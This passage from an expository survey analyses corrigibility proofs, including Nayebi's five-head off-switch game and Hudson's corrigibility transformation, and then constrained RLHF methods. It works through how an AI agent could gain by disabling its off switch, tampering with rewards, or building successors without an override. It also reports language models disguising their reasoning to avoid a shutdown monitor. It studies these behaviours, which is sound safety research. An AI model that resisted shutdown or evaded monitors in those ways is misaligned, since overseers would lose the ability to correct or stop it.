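where w is the initial weight of the true environment. Every extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L it requires, and the limit on these steps doubles with it. Even if C were zero, a 20-bit event would need an L of about a million. If the true environment took 100 bits to describe, the limit would then be about 7 billion steps. This is an upper bound, and the actual number may be much lower.

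Ebtekar and Cohen present no experiments, and no computer can run their agent exactly, because it would have to consider every possible program. They hope that neural networks can approximate it, since trained networks also seem to favour simple explanations. But an approximation would bring back the errors in learned values. The proof holds only if the agent keeps giving weight to disasters for which it has no evidence, and ordinary training does little to make a network do that.

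The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent might not attempt it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors if formal verification can establish that those mentors are safe. The guarantee depends entirely on the mentors never doing the harmful thing, including in situations that the agent's earlier actions have created. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the override, and that a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop that successor.

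## Can safety be kept above task reward in AI assistants?

An AI assistant that writes code or manages someone's accounts has no bridge to fall off, but it may have a reason to keep running when people want to stop it. An assistant can't finish its task once someone has switched it off, so almost any task reward gives it an incentive to prevent that. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown all the same. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their criteria for an agent with a shutdown button:

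1. It shuts down when asked.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its task as usual.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third of the five, because an agent should perhaps encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

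Nayebi's design is a summing arbiter with five subagents, called heads, four of them for safety. Nayebi proves that the safety heads always outweigh the task head, even though the weights are finite.

### The off-switch game

The proof concerns a one-round game in which the assistant is considering an action *a*. It can carry out *a* without asking, which disables the off switch, or it can switch itself off, or it can wait for approval. It can also send the human a message. If it waits, the human replies either ON, and the assistant carries out *a*, or OFF, and it shuts down. The assistant and the human may each see only part of the situation.

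The five heads score the round as follows. The last column has a set of weights that satisfies the theorem.

| Head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | α₁ = 34 |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in the expected chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing | α₂ = 23 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every statement in the message is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 22 |
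| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a list of side quantities chosen by the designer | α₄ = 21 |
| U₅, task | The ordinary task reward, between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

U₂ and U₄ lie between −1 and 0. Let c_min be the impact score closest to zero that isn't zero, so that any impact at all costs at least |c_min|. The theorem requires the weights to decrease from α₁ to α₅ and to satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5 .$$

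Nayebi labels these conditions W1, W2 and W3. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.1, their right-hand sides are 33.5, 11.5 and 20, so the weights 34, 22 and 21 are large enough to satisfy them.

| What the assistant does | Task result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, tells the truth, has no impact | Worst (−1) | 55 |
| Waits, tells the truth, has the smallest impact | Best (+1) | 54.9 |
| Waits, lies, has no impact | Best (+1) | 13 |
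| Waits, lies, has the largest impact | Worst (−1) | −10 |
| Acts without asking, tells the truth, has no impact | Best (+1) | −11 |

Waiting scores one point higher than acting even when everything else favours acting, because the deference score differs by 2 between waiting and not waiting, while everything ranked below it can change by only a limited amount. By the same argument, an assistant that waits will put telling the truth first, then avoiding impact, then maximising task reward. A finite sum therefore behaves like strict priority in this game.

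The bound on task reward is essential. If B rises from 1 to 1.1, the second row scores 55.0 and the first 54.9, so the assistant accepts some impact for the sake of the task. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi made the same objection to earlier proposals, noting that an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. A designer would have to clip an ordinary reward model's scores to a fixed range before using it as the task head.

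Small probabilities made every finite penalty inadequate on the bridge, but they don't weaken the deference head, because it scores the assistant's own choice to wait or not. They do matter for the impact head, which scores changes in expected quantities. Here c_min has the same role as q, the chance of a fall, had on the bridge. If an action can change one of ten side quantities by a probability of 0.001, c_min is −0.0001 and α₄ has to exceed 20,000. Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to the next multiple of some step, so that the smallest penalty can't be tiny. This works if the assistant calculates impacts exactly, but if it estimates them, an action with no impact may get an estimate of 0.0001, which a step of 0.1 would round up to 0.1, a thousand times larger.

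The switch-access head penalises any change in whether the switch works, so an assistant that repairs a broken switch gets the same −1 as one that breaks a working switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that, under Soares and colleagues' broader definition of corrigibility, agents should repair broken safety measures. The proof also relies on this head's score being 0 whenever the assistant waits, which is false if the human approves an action that happens to break the switch.

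### What the human has to do

The theorem makes the assistant wait for approval whenever it can, whereas the agent in Overman and Bayati's similar game learned to ask on only some steps. Always waiting moves much of the responsibility for safety to the human. In Nayebi's example, the proposed action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant then does harm every time, even though it meets all the criteria that apply to a single round.

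Nayebi adds two assumptions to show that the human benefits on average. The human must say OFF whenever the action has a lower expected value than shutting down, and shutting down must not be harmful on average. The first assumption is hard to satisfy for someone who approves hundreds of actions a day.

It also matters which human the agent defers to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. It describes designing agents that are corrigible but still refuse misuse as an unsolved problem. Nayebi's deference head gives +1 for waiting no matter who controls the switch, so the design needs some other way to keep control from people who shouldn't have it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean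 Utilities* (2025) proposes ranking instructions instead, with moral principles set at the system level taking strict priority over anything a user asks. A robot told to take the car and fetch a coffee would then refuse if it couldn't do so without killing someone. The paper concedes that such a ranking is much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, as they normally are in an assistant's work.

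### Accuracy of the heads

Nayebi's second theorem allows for errors. It uses three margins, which measure by how much the weights satisfy W1, W2 and W3:

$$\Delta_1=2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_2=2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_3=|c_{\min}|\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5 .$$

For the weights in the table, they are 1, 21 and 0.1. Let ε_model be the largest difference between the learned total and the true total over all possible histories of the game, and let ε_ctrl be the amount by which the assistant's expected total falls short of the best possible. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

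$$\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big).$$

The first bracket is about 11, so the second must be below about 0.0009 to keep the probability of failure under 1 per cent, although the totals range from −101 to 57.

This is stricter than necessary. Nayebi measures ε_ctrl in the true total, so it already includes any harm from errors in the learned total, and the 4ε_model term can be dropped. An assistant that perfectly maximises the learned total has an ε_ctrl of at most 2ε_model. If each head can be off by up to h, the total can be off by up to 101h, and a 1 per cent guarantee needs h to be below about 0.0000045.

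With better weights (2,000, 1,002, 1,001, 1,000 and 1), each head can be off by about 0.00008. No other weights do noticeably better while c_min is −0.1, because they have the same kind of error floor as the penalties in the previous section.

The abstract makes the requirement sound easier to meet, because it refers to heads learned to a given mean-squared error, while the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. Suppose a truthfulness head scores one statement in a million wrongly, giving a lie +1 instead of −1. Its mean-squared error is 0.000004, but its largest error is 2, which the weight of 22 turns into 44 points. A language model can receive more texts than anyone could test, and some users will search for the ones that the heads score wrongly. A uniform error limit of this size isn't plausible for a learned judgement of truth or impact.

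Deference is an exception. If waiting means calling a particular function, a few lines of ordinary code can check whether the assistant did it, and the head has no error at all. Suppose the designer also clips the other heads' outputs to their proper ranges. Waiting then has the higher learned total whenever

$$2\alpha_1>\alpha_2+2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2B\alpha_5 .$$

For the weights in the table, the right-hand side is 90, so raising α₁ from 34 to 46 is enough to guarantee that an assistant that picks the highest total always waits, however wrong the other four heads are. A permission check that blocks every unapproved action would provide the same guarantee without any weights. The human who gives permission may have to rely on what the assistant reports, so a mistake by the truthfulness head can still lead to harm.

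The guarantee also assumes that the agent adds up the heads and picks the action with the highest total. A language model trained on the total doesn't do this when it writes an answer. It relies on habits that scored well in training, and the theorem doesn't limit how far those habits fall short of the highest total. Showing that ε_ctrl is tiny would require first showing that the model almost never fails.

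In the first version, from July 2025, Nayebi called the framework implementable and suggested a way to measure each head on current language models: the probability of a stop token for deference, fact-checking against retrieved documents for truthfulness, distances between the model's internal states for impact, and an ordinary reward model for the task. Nayebi acknowledged that the measures of truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens but would need richer data for agents that work for hours with tools. In the revised abstract of November 2025, Nayebi instead claims the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game. In the published version, Nayebi says the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models and leaves learning the heads to future work. Neither the first version nor the published one reports an experiment.

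### More than one round

Real assistants act many times, so Nayebi's third theorem extends the game to T rounds and adds up each round's total with a discount factor γ. It also lets the assistant create copies of itself. The copies are corrigible because the theorem defines the copying action so that they inherit the assistant's heads and weights.

Adding rounds brings back the incentive to disable the off switch, which the design was meant to remove. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the human is about to switch the assistant off, and an assistant that has been switched off scores 0 for deference in every later round. With the weights in the table, an assistant that disables the switch now loses at most 112 points: 68 for deference, 23 for switch access and 21 for impact. It can then earn 34 points in each later round by waiting for approval. These total up to 306 points after discounting, so the assistant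 disables the switch to keep earning points for deference.

The theorem rules this out with an extra condition. Every margin has to exceed

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big),$$

which bounds what the assistant could gain in all later rounds. At γ = 0.9 and with the same weights, ε₀ is 1,818, and the smallest margin is 0.1. According to the proof in the first version, suitable weights exist if γ is below both ½ and |c_min|/(2 + |c_min|). The second limit is one third at best, and 0.048 for c_min = −0.1.

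Even this is too generous. The proof makes the third margin larger by raising α₄, but α₂ and α₃ have to stay above α₄, and the first margin requires α₁ to be more than one and a half times α₄. The four weights therefore add up to more than 4.5α₄, and the condition can hold only if

$$\gamma<\frac{|c_{\min}|}{9+|c_{\min}|}.$$

That is 0.1 at best, and 0.011 for c_min = −0.1. An assistant with such a discount factor hardly looks beyond the present round.

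For larger γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, but this can't work if the same clipping applies in every round. If each round's total reward must lie between −R and R, a choice can gain at most 2R in the current round, but up to 2Rγ/(1 − γ) over later rounds. The current round's maximum is larger only when γ is below ½.

Where the condition does hold, the resulting bounds are weak:

- **Failure.** The bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors, as Nayebi stresses, but it also contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … with one term per round. At γ = 0.09, ten rounds multiply the errors by nearly 3 billion.
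- **Loss of control.** Nayebi represents the erosion of human oversight by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Over 100 rounds, this bound is never below 99.5 per cent.
- **Benefit to the human.** The guarantee requires the worst average task reward in any round to be at least as high as the largest reward possible. The two must then be equal, in which case the formula for the permitted error gives zero.

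The one-round theorem still holds despite these objections. An assistant could apply it separately in each round, evaluating the four safety heads on the current round alone and considering future rounds only for the task. It would then have no incentive to disable the switch, because future deference would no longer count. But this agent is closer to the vetoes described earlier than to the agent in the third theorem, which maximises the discounted sum of all five heads.

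Nayebi also asks what anyone can guarantee about an agent after hackers have changed it, and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, Nayebi constructs an agent that runs it and breaks the rules if the program stops. A program that could check every agent could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. People can still prove that a particular agent is safe, or restrict agents to a kind they can check.

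As a partial remedy, Nayebi proposes running the agent many times and checking its behaviour over only a limited number of steps. In the first version's proof, an agent passes as safe if it misbehaves in fewer than a quarter of the runs, after allowing for noise added to protect privacy. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass, so the test can't show that the probability of misbehaviour is zero.

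### Is one reward really not enough?

Nayebi's paper begins with an impossibility result that no single reward stream can meet all five criteria. Yet the design adds its five heads into a single number. Nayebi acknowledges this and says the gaps between the weights avoid the problem.

The more important difference is in what the two results assume about the rewards. The impossibility result concerns environments where shutting down earns 0 for ever, catastrophic states always earn a positive reward, and one action lets the agent replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one. An agent that maximises discounted reward will take that action and avoid shutdown. The five heads do better because they reward the assistant for waiting and because the one-round game has no later rewards to replace.

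In a long game with the same tampering action, the five-head assistant would also have an incentive to tamper. It can earn at most 57 points per round without tampering, so tampering would bring it at least 57 more points in every later round. At γ = 0.9, those gains are worth at least 513 points, while it could lose at most 158 in the current round. The number of heads doesn't affect this calculation. The design also satisfies Continuity because it is a finite weighted sum, so it can't give safety strict priority in every environment. It does give safety strict priority in the one-round game because the designer knows B and c_min beforehand.

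Other researchers have tried to build corrigible agents with a single reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to meet all five criteria, and a sixth, with one discounted utility function. It also describes an agent that provably meets these criteria but is still less corrigible than desired, so the criteria may be incomplete.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a more recent construction. In its example, an agent has to reach a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target earns a reward of 10, the detour to the button reduces the reward by 1, and the tile triggers a request half the time.

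| Plan | Original value | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9 + δ |

The original agent refuses to shut down. If the designer forbids refusals, the agent presses the button instead. The designer could penalise that too, but, as Hudson observes, people can't list every way of blocking a request, and the agent may notice ways they missed.

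The transformation first gives the agent a way to refuse requests without losing reward, so it has no reason to sacrifice reward to refuse in some other way. It then rewards each plan with the value the plan would have had if the agent refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. The best plan is now to go straight to the target and accept requests. The agent receives its reward at the moment it chooses a plan, and the discount factor is zero, so it gains nothing by preserving itself. Nayebi's impossibility result doesn't apply because it assumes a discount factor above zero.

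Hudson proves that the agent performs as well as the original until the first request arrives, but the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests when it can do so without losing reward. In small grid worlds, agents trained in the ordinary way resisted updates, while agents trained on the transformed goal accepted them. Hudson also described the transformed goal to language models in their prompts, which greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This supports the idea, though a model that follows a prompt hasn't necessarily acquired the goal.

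The transformation protects people's ability to correct the agent, but the agent will still cross the bridge if the original reward favours crossing, unless someone intervenes in time.

### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Developers have trained language models with separate signals for task and safety. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses one signal. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) splits this signal in two, training a reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful and a cost model on judgements of which is more harmful.

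*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes two parts of the cost model's training. One raises the cost of the more harmful answer in each pair relative to the other answer. The second trains the model to use zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe, by pushing the cost above zero for answers people labelled unsafe and below zero for those they labelled safe.

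With r for the reward and c for the cost, the language model is trained to

$$\text{maximise}\ \ \mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c]\le d .$$

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the program turns this into a single objective, r − λ(c − d), and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. Dai and colleagues estimate the left-hand side of the constraint with a moving average of recent costs, and alternate between updating the language model and updating λ. They also divide the combined signal by 1 + λ, so the reward's share is 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

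This applies the Lagrangian weight from the robot benchmarks to text. For any λ, a harmful answer outscores a safe one if its extra reward is more than λ times its extra cost. If λ is 2, an answer with a cost of 1 outscores one with a cost of −1 when its reward is more than 4 points higher.

The limit applies to the average over all prompts and answers, and not to each prompt. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this a relaxed version of the safety problem. It is weaker than the budgets in earlier sections because these costs can be negative, so a very harmless answer can make up for a harmful one. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts ask for dangerous help and the model gives it every time, at a cost of 10. If its other answers have an average cost of −0.2, the overall average is

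$$0.01\times10-0.99\times0.2=-0.098,$$

which satisfies a limit of zero.

With a single λ, the way the model treats dangerous prompts also depends on how common they are in training. If the developer adds more harmless prompts, the average cost falls, λ falls with it, and a smaller gain in reward is enough to outweigh the harm in an answer. Likewise, the best choice on the bridge under a risk budget depended on how many runs started at J.

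Later methods change the constraint or how it is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), or HC-RLHF, keeps the separate reward and cost models but requires the limit to hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) traces this requirement to the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm must keep the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit below a chosen level. This addresses a weakness of the earlier method, which could meet the limit on its training data by luck. But the confidence applies to the outcome of training. If the limit is on an average, 95 per cent confidence that the model meets it does not show that the model is safe on any particular prompt, and the model in the example above could pass.

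RAD, a 2026 method, constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. In the standard form of such a constraint, the share of answers above any given cost can't be larger than in some comparison distribution, so harmless answers can't make up for harmful ones. The model may still give as many harmful answers as the comparison allows, and may give them all to the same few prompts.

Other variants mainly simplify training or reduce the compute it needs. SafeDPO, from 2025, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty in place of the adjusted multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates its answer.

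Violation rates for these methods can also miss harmful answers. In one test, HC-RLHF scores each answer with its own trained reward and cost models, and counts the answer as harmful if its cost is above zero. A test of this kind shows whether the language model has learned to give answers that the cost model scores as safe. If the cost model wrongly scores a harmful answer as safe, both the training and the test miss it.

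A developer who wanted a limit that held for every prompt could generate several answers, discard those with a cost above zero and choose the most helpful of the rest, or refuse if none were left. This would rule out any answer that the cost model scored as harmful, however helpful it was. Harmful answers that the cost model failed to detect could still get through, and choosing the most helpful answer could favour them, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often one that complies.
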